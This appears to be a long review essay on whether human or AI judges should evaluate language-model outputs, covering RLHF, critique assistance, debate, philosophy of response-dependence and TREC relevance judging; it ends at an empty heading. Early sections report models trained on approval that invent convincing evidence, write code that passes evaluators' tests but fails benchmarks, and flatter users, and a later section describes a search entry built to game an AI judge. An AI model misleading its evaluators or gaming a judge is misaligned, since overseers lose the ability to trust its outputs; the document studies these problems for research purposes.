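Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to questions about the long texts in QuALITY and argue for its choice. They trained it once with a reward model for that task and once with a general reward model trained on users' preferences between chatbots. They trained another small model to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had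 shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then judged the answers. They could consult the text and had three minutes per answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Texts, task-specific reward | Texts, general reward | Programs |
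|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a yes-or-no question, worse than chance. They didn't try less hard, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. On the text task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, its program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program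 passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed in a way the evaluator could easily see.

However, the training had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model was given only the opening of each text. In 86% to 88% of cases, by GPT-4o's estimate, the opening did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the text. Neither model had enough information to identify the right answer, so the training could reward little except a plausible argument.

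When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full texts and switched to a newer model that reasoned step by step, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the texts still cut, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's team defended the missing information as realistic because real evaluators can't check everything either.

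The critique undermines the claim that ordinary training produces misleading models, but not the measurement of the evaluators, who had the text and still approved about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. Three minutes is far too short to read several thousand words, but many paid raters work under similar limits. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They found that the programming model's input cut off roughly a third of the problems, but they did not retrain that model.

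They accept that optimising for approval can mislead people, and has done so in products trained on users' feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot extremely flattering. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports an experiment in which RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace scenario, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

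### Helping people to find flaws

One proposed remedy is assisted evaluation, in which a model looks for flaws in an answer and a person makes the final judgment. It relies on the idea that checking a criticism is easier than finding the flaw. For example, someone who missed a bug can often confirm it once another reader points to the line.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Some people wrote summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw, and others looked for it. Readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques, so they still missed more than half of the flaws with help. The critiques also raised the number of valid criticisms they submitted per summary from 0.62 to 0.96. The share of their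 criticisms that were valid was 71% with help and 73% without, so the critiques did not make them much more gullible.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than other contractors did. For mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it caught alone, with fewer false alarms, so their main contribution was to throw out its bad criticisms.

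Critiques also showed that human raters can miss problems in answers they rate highly. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one person had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique rated the answer substantially lower in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so 6% of the time. This test had no planted errors to check against, so some of the extra low ratings may have been mistakes that the critiques caused.

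### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner, in the hope that lies are easier to refute than to defend. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the person can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which people and AI judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, where the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that such comparisons can make consultancy look artificially weak, because the consultant must defend answers it would not otherwise give.

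*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested elaborate forms of assistance against a harder baseline, in which people could consult a strong model that was free to give its own answer. Across two studies, the more elaborate forms gave no overall advantage. According to the paper, no published test known at the time had shown such an advantage with human judges and a modern frontier model.

The best recent result for debate comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their 507 participants answered questions about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the safety of "mirror life". In the main experiment, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy barely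 changed, going from 51% to 49%.

The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return towards chance. A second group rose from 52% to 63% after reading a debate, but the rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Discussing the question with other participants then did not improve accuracy further. Combining people's separate verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence worked best, raising accuracy from 46% to 65%. The consultant again had to defend the false statement half the time, so the study does not answer the challenge in *Confirmation bias*.

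Debate helped AI judges less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. But both were far more accurate before reading anything than the people were after reading a debate. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a promising way for people to oversee AI. A supporter of the fallback view could conclude the opposite from the same figures, at least for questions with known answers.

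### Does an assisted person still judge independently?

Assistance can raise people's accuracy simply because they copy a better judge. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, to the questions on which it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

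Some forms of help make people worse at catching a model's errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who checked facts with the model's verdict, evidence and reasoning in front of them did worse than unaided raters on items the model had got wrong. Showing raters a debate or a list of search results did not have this effect, but neither helped when the model was right, and the raters may have ignored them.

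Critiques leave more for people to decide, but the model still directs their attention. In Saunders and colleagues' study, most of the criticisms that assisted readers submitted came straight from the model, and the readers edited only 15% of the ones they used. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own. A contractor who works this way can remove false criticisms but is less likely to notice a flaw the critic missed.

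A similar problem arose when Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split questions into parts and pass the uncertain parts to people. This helped with fact-finding and long texts but not with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the model wrote questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

### What noisy raters can still add

Defenders of the layer view can accept most of this evidence and still argue that people are worth consulting. Random mistakes tend to cancel out when several people judge the same item. If each of five people is right with probability p, independently of the others, their majority is right with probability

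10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.7 this gives 0.84. The real gains are smaller because people make some of the same mistakes, but Xu and colleagues found that a majority of up to three people scored 6.4 points higher than one person. Employers can also train raters and choose them for expertise. Hosking and colleagues recommend using a trained pool of raters with good incentives, or carefully combining several raters' judgments.

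Taking a majority vote makes errors more likely when most evaluators fall for the same trick. If each evaluator approves a wrong answer with probability 0.65, about the rate Wen and colleagues measured after training, a majority of five approves it with probability 0.76. Practice and bonuses did not prevent these errors, since Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators both. Confidence can help identify the better verdicts. Among Carro and colleagues' participants, accuracy after a debate was 61% overall but 75% for verdicts given with at least 85% confidence. Keeping only those verdicts meant discarding nearly three-quarters of the total.

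The stronger part of the layer view's reply is that human judgment is more independent of the chatbot's, so a person can catch errors that an AI judge misses. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. An AI judge with similar training passes 95% of the correct answers but catches only 20 of the wrong ones, because it shares the chatbot's misconceptions. Its verdicts are right 87.5% of the time. A person who is right 70% of the time on correct and wrong answers alike is less accurate overall but catches 70 of the 100 errors. The person also rejects 270 correct answers, so they are the better judge only if missing an error does more harm than rejecting a correct answer, or if someone can easily recheck the rejected answers.

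In Xu and colleagues' data, the majority of people was right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on 8.9% of the questions. A perfect method for choosing between them would therefore have raised the model's accuracy from 68.9% to about 78%, but the best method they tried, which used the confidence of both, reached only 69.3%. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. People were better than the model at spotting social manipulation in those tasks, but worse at spotting technical threats. The participants were laypeople, and experts might have corrected more of the model's errors.

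Supporters of the fallback view can reply that another AI system might supply the independent opinion. Carro and colleagues tested panels of seven AI judges, some of them prompted to hold false beliefs. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when the panel mixed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but not when it consisted of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different persona, so the variety of models may not account for the whole gain.

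## Is human judgement the standard itself or only a way of measuring it?

We can say a rater made a mistake only if there is something for the rater to be mistaken about. Wen and colleagues could count their evaluators' errors because each program was either correct or not. They couldn't have counted errors that way if they had asked which of two jokes was funnier. Whether a sum is right or a patient recovers doesn't depend on what raters think, but whether a joke is funny, a tone is respectful or an answer is useful to its reader depends at least partly on how people respond.

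### Response-dependence

Philosophers call a quality response-dependent if having it consists, at least partly, in tending to produce a certain response in people. Mark Johnston introduced the term in 1989, though the idea is much older. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that an object's colour is its power to produce a certain sensation in whoever looks at it. Accounts of response-dependence usually start from a formula:

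x is C if and only if x would tend to produce response R in people S under conditions K.

For a joke, C is "funny" and R is amusement. S might be adults who speak the language, and K might be hearing the joke told competently while in the mood for one. The formula includes the words "would tend to" because a joke can be funny before anybody has heard it. A developer who asks whether a chatbot's answers are useful must likewise decide whose response counts, under what conditions, and what response would show that an answer was useful.

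The formula isn't enough by itself, because it also holds for sums, which competent mathematicians who take their time will judge correct if and only if they are correct. The philosopher Crispin Wright therefore asks which side of the formula explains the other. Mathematicians judge a sum correct because it is correct, but a joke is funny because people tend to find it funny. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates similarly asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

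People make mistakes when they check a sum, so a more accurate tool can replace them. But when they hear a joke, their response is itself the standard for whether it is funny. An automated humour score is a prediction of that response, and it is wrong if the two differ. One person can still be wrong about a joke, for example by mishearing it or not belonging to its intended audience.

Most of what developers want to evaluate mixes both kinds of quality. A warning that ibuprofen weakens lisinopril is correct or incorrect regardless of anyone's opinion, but whether it is clear depends on the woman with the sore knee. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) give an example from web search in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*. A page that recommends lemons is on topic for the query "do lemons cure cancer?", but they think a judge should mark it as not relevant because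 it is probably false.

### The gold-standard argument

Search researchers have debated this question in detail because their field has long relied on human verdicts. NIST runs an annual evaluation of search systems called the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). People write down what they want to know, and each competing system returns a ranked list of documents. The person who wrote the request decides which of the top-ranked documents are relevant, and those decisions become the answer key for scoring the systems. One year's evaluation, with 50 requests and 129 systems, produced more than 86,000 documents to judge. Judging them took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000.

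Faggioli and colleagues present cases for and against using a language model to produce the relevance judgements that search systems are scored against. Their main objection is that "LLMs are not people". A search engine exists to help people find information, so only the person who uses the results can tell which ones helped. Clarke and Dietz build on this objection, arguing that a search system's job is to predict which documents are relevant, so a model whose judgements closely match people's may just be a good search system. In their view, human judgements have a special status because they come from the people search is supposed to serve.

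Soboroff (2024) also argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that no system can score higher than the answer key. Suppose ten pages are useful for a query, but the key lists only eight of them. An old system returns those eight and two useless pages, while a new system returns all ten useful pages. Both score 8 out of 10, so the scores don't show the improvement. If a language model wrote the key, a newer model that finds useful pages the first one missed gets no credit for them and may even lose points.

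Soboroff, of NIST, accepts that human answer keys have the same limit. A TREC evaluation couldn't show that a system had outperformed the assessors, and he dismisses "super-human" scores on such benchmarks as measurement error. He prefers the human limit because search engines exist to extend people's ability to understand information, which makes human performance the ideal.

The limit matters more for some kinds of quality than for others. If the assessor rejected the two missing pages because she misunderstood their pharmacology, the human key misses a real improvement. But if "useful" means useful to her, and she read both pages carefully and got nothing from them, there was no improvement. The gold-standard argument is therefore sound for qualities that depend on a person's response and weak for the rest.

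These researchers still see some uses for AI judges. Soboroff suggests using a model to look for a human assessor's mistakes. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), which Clarke co-wrote, proposes tests and guardrails for building answer keys partly from models' judgements.

### Is an accurate prediction good enough?

A supporter of the fallback view can accept that an automated score is only a prediction but still argue that predictions are often good enough to use. Faggioli and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, judge 10,828 passages that TREC assessors had already judged. The model's kappa with the assessors was only 0.26, compared with 0.52 between two groups of people in a similar experiment. But when they ranked the competing systems by each set of verdicts, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.86, close to the 0.90 an earlier study found between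 rankings based on two sets of human verdicts. Each GPT-3.5 verdict cost about one cent, compared with 25 cents for a human verdict on a similar task.

Rankings can agree better than individual verdicts because errors that favour no particular system tend to cancel out, though systematic errors don't. Soboroff describes research in which models tended to call an irrelevant passage relevant when it contained words from the query. A system that returns passages full of the query's words would consistently benefit from that error.

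A systematic error in judging can badly affect the scores of the best systems. In an experiment published in 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues replaced the assessors' verdicts with random ones, and the best systems came out looking like the worst. Other researchers later explained that systems score well under random verdicts by returning the same documents as their competitors, but the best systems do well partly by finding documents that the others miss. An AI judge is far better than random, but it too could underrate the best systems.

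An exit poll can predict an election very accurately, but the votes still decide who won. Countries count them even when the poll is accurate because the losers have to accept the result. Few people would demand a full count of users' judgements of a search engine, so a company that can predict those judgements accurately could reasonably stop collecting most of them. It would still need to collect some from time to time, since users' needs change.

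### Paid assessors are not the users

Most human evaluation doesn't collect users' responses either. Soboroff describes the TREC assessor's verdict as a prediction. In effect, the assessor is saying that she would include a document in a report on the topic, but she never writes the report. Another assessor with the same request would make different choices, and Faggioli and colleagues note that even one person's view of what is relevant changes over time.

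This weakens Clarke and Dietz's argument that a model can't provide the gold standard because it isn't a person carrying out an information task. A paid assessor's information task is somewhat artificial. A crowdworker who rates the answer about ibuprofen doesn't have the patient's sore knee or take lisinopril. The crowdworker and the AI judge are both predicting how useful the answer would be to the patient, and whichever predicts better should do the scoring.

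The AI judge may well predict what searchers want better than human assessors do. Soboroff quotes Thomas and colleagues' 2024 study of a major commercial search engine, in which a model's labels "proved more accurate than any third-party labeler, including staff". A third-party labeller is anyone other than the person who made the search. Thomas and colleagues chose their model and prompt by comparing the output with feedback from real searchers, so searchers remained the standard even though the model replaced the paid assessors.

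Assessors do have the advantage of being human, like the users, and of having looked for information themselves, so their errors may differ from a model's. Faggioli and colleagues point out that disagreements between people usually don't change which system wins, and they want researchers to test whether models differ systematically from users. That possible difference is a reason to check a model against people, but it doesn't make any person's rating the standard.

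### Reactions and considered judgement

Users' immediate reactions may be the wrong standard too. The woman with the sore knee might give a warm, reassuring answer five stars, then take them back when a pharmacist tells her what it left out. In 1989 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that something is valuable if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, by which he meant imagining it as fully and vividly as possible. His proposal makes K in the formula for response-dependence much more demanding. On this view, an answer is useful if the patient would call it useful once she understood her situation.

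If the standard is what people would judge when informed and after reflection, it favours automation in some ways. An AI judge that knows pharmacology might predict a patient's informed verdict better than she could before being informed. It could also correct for the influence that a confident style has on people's approval, which they would presumably not endorse on reflection.

But nobody can observe a perfectly informed response, so someone has to decide how much information the patient should have, who should explain it to her and how long she should think about it. Different choices can produce different verdicts. Explanations can also persuade people of things that aren't true, as may have happened when Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's reasoning. A developer can test part of the prediction by informing some patients and asking them again. That takes fewer people than rating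 every answer, but more of each person's time.

### Who checks the checker?

If a developer checks an AI judge against crowdworkers, somebody should check the crowdworkers too, perhaps by comparing them with doctors. But doctors also make mistakes, and a panel of specialists that checked them would itself need checking, so adding evaluators can't end the regress. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) note in *Who Validates the Validators?* that a developer can make sure an AI judge matches her own verdicts completely only by grading every output herself, which would make the judge pointless.

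The regress can stop at something other than an opinion, such as an outcome. A blood test a week later shows whether the patient's kidneys are working normally, however convincing anyone found the chatbot's answer. But outcomes are often slow to appear and hard to interpret. Her kidneys might have been fine even if the advice was bad. In mathematics, a proof checker can settle whether a proof is valid, provided the formal statement matches what its author meant.

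For response-dependent qualities, the regress can stop at the affected person's own verdict. If the patient says she found the answer patronising, a panel of specialists can't overrule her by pointing out that most patients wouldn't. She may misremember or be too polite to complain, so a careful researcher would ask her soon afterwards and in private. Her authority covers only her own response, so she can report that the warning was clear to her but not that it was medically complete.

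The regress therefore supports the layer view less than it seems to. Every automated judge needs to be checked against something outside itself, but that does not have to be a human evaluator. An outcome or a proof, when available, is a better check than an opinion. When neither is available and the quality being judged depends on how people respond, the check has to come from the people affected rather than from paid raters.

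### Criteria that change during grading

Even the person whose judgement counts may not know in advance what she wants. Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers create automated checks for a language model's output. GPT-4 suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each, either as code or as instructions for an AI judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

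Nine developers with experience of language models tried the tool on a task in which a model had to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Several changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Two began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, both wanted to accept outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. Others added criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of error. One developer admitted marking an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks.

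Some criteria turned out to be ambiguous. All nine developers wanted no hashtags in the output, but one meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to return "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both developers the same check for the symbol, which suited only one of them. A more capable model would not have solved this by itself, because the first developer worked out what they wanted only after grading several outputs.

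Criteria drift has at least two explanations. The developers may have had a fixed standard all along and discovered it by looking at examples, as a teacher adjusts a marking scheme after reading the first few essays. Or they may have formed the standard as they went. Shankar and colleagues lean towards the second. They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the developers were adapting them to the model's outputs. They compare this with courts, which keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive.

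If they are right, a rubric written once and given to an AI judge will go out of date whenever the model or its users change, which supports the layer view that people must keep setting the criteria. But not every change is an improvement. The two developers who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have learned that the strict version was pointless, or they may have lowered their standards to fit a mediocre model. An AI judge that kept to the original rule would have made the change visible. Eight of the nine developers were pleasantly surprised by how well the tool's suggestions matched what they wanted, so drafting criteria can already be partly automated. The study was small, lasted about an hour per person and used a single main task.

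The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* recommends instead that experts identify the information a good answer must contain and that a model search each answer for it. For the ibuprofen question, a doctor would list the interaction with lisinopril and the risk to the kidneys, and would not have to give a long answer a single score. Criteria drift limits this method too, because the doctor may think of a missing item only after seeing an answer that gets it wrong.

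### When several ratings are defensible

A person may also have no single verdict for an automated judge to predict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study cases in which one person considers more than one rating reasonable, usually because the instructions are vague or context is missing. This differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each person has a definite view. Most rating forms allow only one answer, so the ratings don't show the difference.

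Suppose a company asks 100 people whether a chatbot's sarcastic reply is toxic. Thirty think "toxic" is the only reasonable answer, 40 think "not toxic" is, and 30 think either is reasonable because the instructions don't mention sarcasm. Everyone has to choose one answer, and the last 30 split evenly, so "toxic" gets 45 votes and "not toxic" gets 55. But 60 people accept "toxic" as a reasonable answer. If the company's policy is to block any reply for which at least half of people accept that answer, it should block this one, even though most people voted "not toxic".

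The company now has to choose between two AI judges. It asks each of them about the reply 100 times, using one form that allows both answers and another that allows only one.

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Either | "Toxic" when forced to choose | Accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Judge A | 30 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Judge B | 42 | 52 | 6 | 45 | 48 |

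When the form allows both options, Judge A's answers match people's exactly, but when it has to choose one, it always picks "toxic". Judge B seldom accepts both answers, and when it does, it splits its forced choices evenly between them. A company that compares only forced choices would pick Judge B, because those choices match the human vote exactly. The company would then let through a reply that it should have blocked under its own policy.

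Collecting more forced choices wouldn't reveal the mistake, since the people and Judge B produce the same 45 votes despite different underlying judgements. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people rate, researchers can recover the underlying judgements from forced choices only if the form provides for doubtful cases. It could, for example, offer "maybe" and tell people to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable.

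The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected using forced-choice ratings, where raters must pick one answer, performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by the researchers' method, which counts every answer a rater considers reasonable. For rating toxicity in a set of online comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small second to last under forced choice, but Mistral Small ranked first under the researchers' method.

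That result depends on what share of the raters who didn't choose "toxic" would also have accepted it. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume this share, because the raters had to pick one label for each comment and weren't asked which others they would accept. In an early version of the analysis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the better judge if the share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small was better if it was 30% or more. Only the raters could have settled which assumption was right.

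Someone also has to decide what to do with a comment that is toxic on one reasonable reading and harmless on another. Guerdan and colleagues leave that decision to whoever uses the judge. A children's app might block such comments and a political forum might allow them, even if both use the same judge and ratings. The decision depends on what kind of place the app or forum should be, so making the judge more accurate can't settle it. But the owner could set a policy once, without reading individual comments.

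### Can a model stand in for the user?

If an automated score is a prediction of people's responses, researchers can test it by letting a model play the user and comparing the results with those of real users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison as part of a randomised study of 1,298 adults in Britain. Each participant read a medical scenario, such as a student's sudden and severe headache, then chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

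The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model. In 300 simulated conversations, the model received a scenario, asked one of the three chatbots for help and answered the same questions. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots.

| | Chatbot alone | Simulated user with chatbot | Real person with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
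| Chose the right action | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

Real people using a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. A developer relying on the simulation would have got a much more favourable impression. The simulation also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find difficult. Where simulated users did 10 percentage points better at choosing an action, real users did only about 2 to 3 points better on average, and that estimate is very uncertain. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. The simulated users were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

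The transcripts suggest why the real conversations went worse. In 16 of the 30 the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out information the chatbot needed. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answers. On average, a chatbot suggested about two conditions, only a third of them correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the right ones. A test of the chatbot's medical knowledge can't detect these problems. For some scenarios, chatbots scored above 80% on related medical exam questions while the participants using them scored below 20%.

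The participants, like the simulated users, were playing patients, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or worse. The chatbots date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues tried only one simple way of simulating users. A newer model, or one trained on transcripts of real patients, might imitate people's omissions and misunderstandings more accurately.

Simulated people have done much better in surveys. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar et al., 2024) had GPT-4 predict how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, and the predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) simulated 1,052 real people. The simulations matched their subjects' answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as the subjects matched their own answers two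 weeks later.

A survey asks everyone the same question and records one answer, and errors in predicting individual answers can cancel out in the average. A patient who consults a chatbot has to decide what to mention, interpret the reply and choose what to believe, and a mistake at any step can change the result. Accurate predictions of survey answers are therefore weak evidence that a model can predict how well people will use a chatbot. Park and colleagues also began with a two-hour interview of each person they simulated, so their method reduced the need for human answers but did not remove it.

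## What happens when a system is built to please its automated judge?

An AI judge may predict human judgments well until developers start using it to build the systems it grades. Researchers call this circularity. The best evidence about it comes from search, where two groups of researchers drew opposite conclusions from the same data.

### The TREC 2024 comparison

Upadhyay and colleagues tested an AI judge during the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference, rather than afterwards on old data. Nineteen teams submitted 77 entries, each of which ranked passages from a collection of about 113 million for 301 queries. The organisers took the queries from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline, so it was very unlikely that a model had seen relevance judgements for them in training. The judge, UMBRELA, is GPT-4o with a prompt that reproduces a method from Bing. It graded passages from 0 (unrelated to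 the query) to 3 (devoted to the query and containing an answer). NIST's assessors graded passages for 27 of the queries on the same scale, without seeing the judge's grades.

The judge's grades and the assessors' grades ranked the entries similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, suggest requiring a tau of 0.9, which is about how well rankings from two sets of human judgements agree. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that AI judgements could replace manual ones to rank systems. The close match depends on averaging over queries, and tau averaged only 0.55 on single queries.

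The judge was more lenient than the assessors. It gave the top grade to 384 passages that the assessors graded one level lower, while the two agreed on the top grade for only 263. For a query about what Marius changed in Rome, the judge gave full marks to a list of clues that described him without naming him, but the assessor marked the list as not relevant. The assessors also made some mistakes. For a query about cancer rates on the "east coast", one gave full marks to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish descent.

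Clarke and Dietz obtained the data and looked at the best entries separately. Any evaluation method can tell a very weak entry from a strong one, so weak entries raise the overall correlation. Among the 20 entries that the assessors ranked highest, tau was 0.51, so the two rankings disagreed on about 24% of pairs. The assessors ranked the judge's top entry fifth, and the judge ranked theirs sixth. Researchers need to compare the best entries because they have to show that a new method beats the best existing ones.

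The judge may not have caused the whole drop. The best entries are hard to separate with only 27 queries, and Clarke and Dietz accept that some of the differences may be noise. A second panel of assessors would probably also have disagreed with the first more often about the top entries than about the rest, but Upadhyay and colleagues had no budget for one.

### An entry designed for the judge

Clarke's team designed one entry to exploit AI judging. It ranked fifth by the grades of UMBRELA, the automated judge, and 28th by those of the human assessors. To build it, the team pooled the top 20 passages from each of 15 ordinary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and had a model compare the best ones in pairs. They ranked the passages mainly by the results of those comparisons. The team used an older prompt from Faggioli and colleagues, not UMBRELA's own.

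Another entry from the same team used AI grades more conventionally, to re-rank the passages in the organisers' baseline ranking from highest grade to lowest. This moved the baseline from ninth place to fourth when human assessors did the scoring, and from seventh to third when the AI judge did. Sorting by AI grades can therefore improve a search engine by human standards too.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would have happened if every team had re-ranked its results with UMBRELA:

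1. They took the list of passages that each entry had submitted for each query.
2. They sorted the list by the grades UMBRELA had already given, and kept the original order where grades were equal.
3. They scored the new list twice, once with UMBRELA's grades and once with the assessors'.

| Entries compared | Kendall's tau, as submitted | Kendall's tau, after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
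| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | -0.40 |

Twelve re-ranked entries scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the assessors'. The scoring formula explains how such a gap arises. The score, called nDCG, adds up the grades of the passages in a list and counts those further down for less. In a common version, the total is

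DCG = g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + g₃/log₂(4) + …

where g₁ is the grade of the first passage, g₂ that of the second, and so on. Dividing by the total for the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a search for "ibuprofen with lisinopril" finds three passages. The first repeats the words of the query but answers nothing, the second gives half an answer and the third explains the danger. An AI judge misled by the repeated words grades them 3, 2 and 0, while an assessor grades them 0, 2 and 3. A system that sorts by the judge's grades keeps this order and earns a perfect 1 from the judge. By the assessor's grades it earns (0 + 1.26 + 1.5) / (3 + 1.26 + 0), or 0.65.

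The figure for the top five is the most striking but also the weakest evidence. Five entries make only ten pairs, and a tau of -0.40 means the two rankings disagreed on seven of them. The assessors' scores for the twelve entries above 0.95 were also within 0.04 of one another, so 27 queries were hardly enough to rank them reliably. The fall among the top 60 is stronger evidence because it is based on 1,770 pairs.

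Re-ranking also consistently raised the entries' scores when the assessors graded them. If every team had used the judge for re-ranking, their search engines would have improved, but the judge would have become much worse at identifying the best one.

### Why a good judge is also a good component

Clarke and Dietz argue that an AI judge and a re-ranker do the same job. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* by using eight existing re-rankers as judges on five years of TREC data. The re-rankers matched or beat UMBRELA in roughly 40% to 50% of comparisons. The more accurate a judge is, the more a developer gains by building it into the product it evaluates, which makes the evaluation circular.

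A judge's grade can be thought of as the human grade plus an error. In a system built without the judge, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. A system that sorts passages by the judge's grades puts at the top both the passages that people would grade highly and those the judge overrates. The errors at the top are then mostly overestimates, which inflates the system's score. Re-ranking also removes differences that the judge could have measured. Once every system orders its passages as the judge would, the judge's scores can differ only because some systems found more of the passages it grades highly.

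Clarke and Dietz cite Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They expect agreement between AI and human judgements to weaken even if nobody cheats, because developers increasingly train search systems on labels that models produce. Few of the 2024 entries used an AI judge internally, so the correlation of 0.89 predates wide adoption of the practice.

The simulation is close to the worst case, because the re-ranker and the judge used identical grades. A team with a different model would copy fewer of the judge's errors. But the designed entry rose to fifth place even without UMBRELA's prompt, so an imperfect copy of the judge can still raise an entry's rank.

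### The 2025 results

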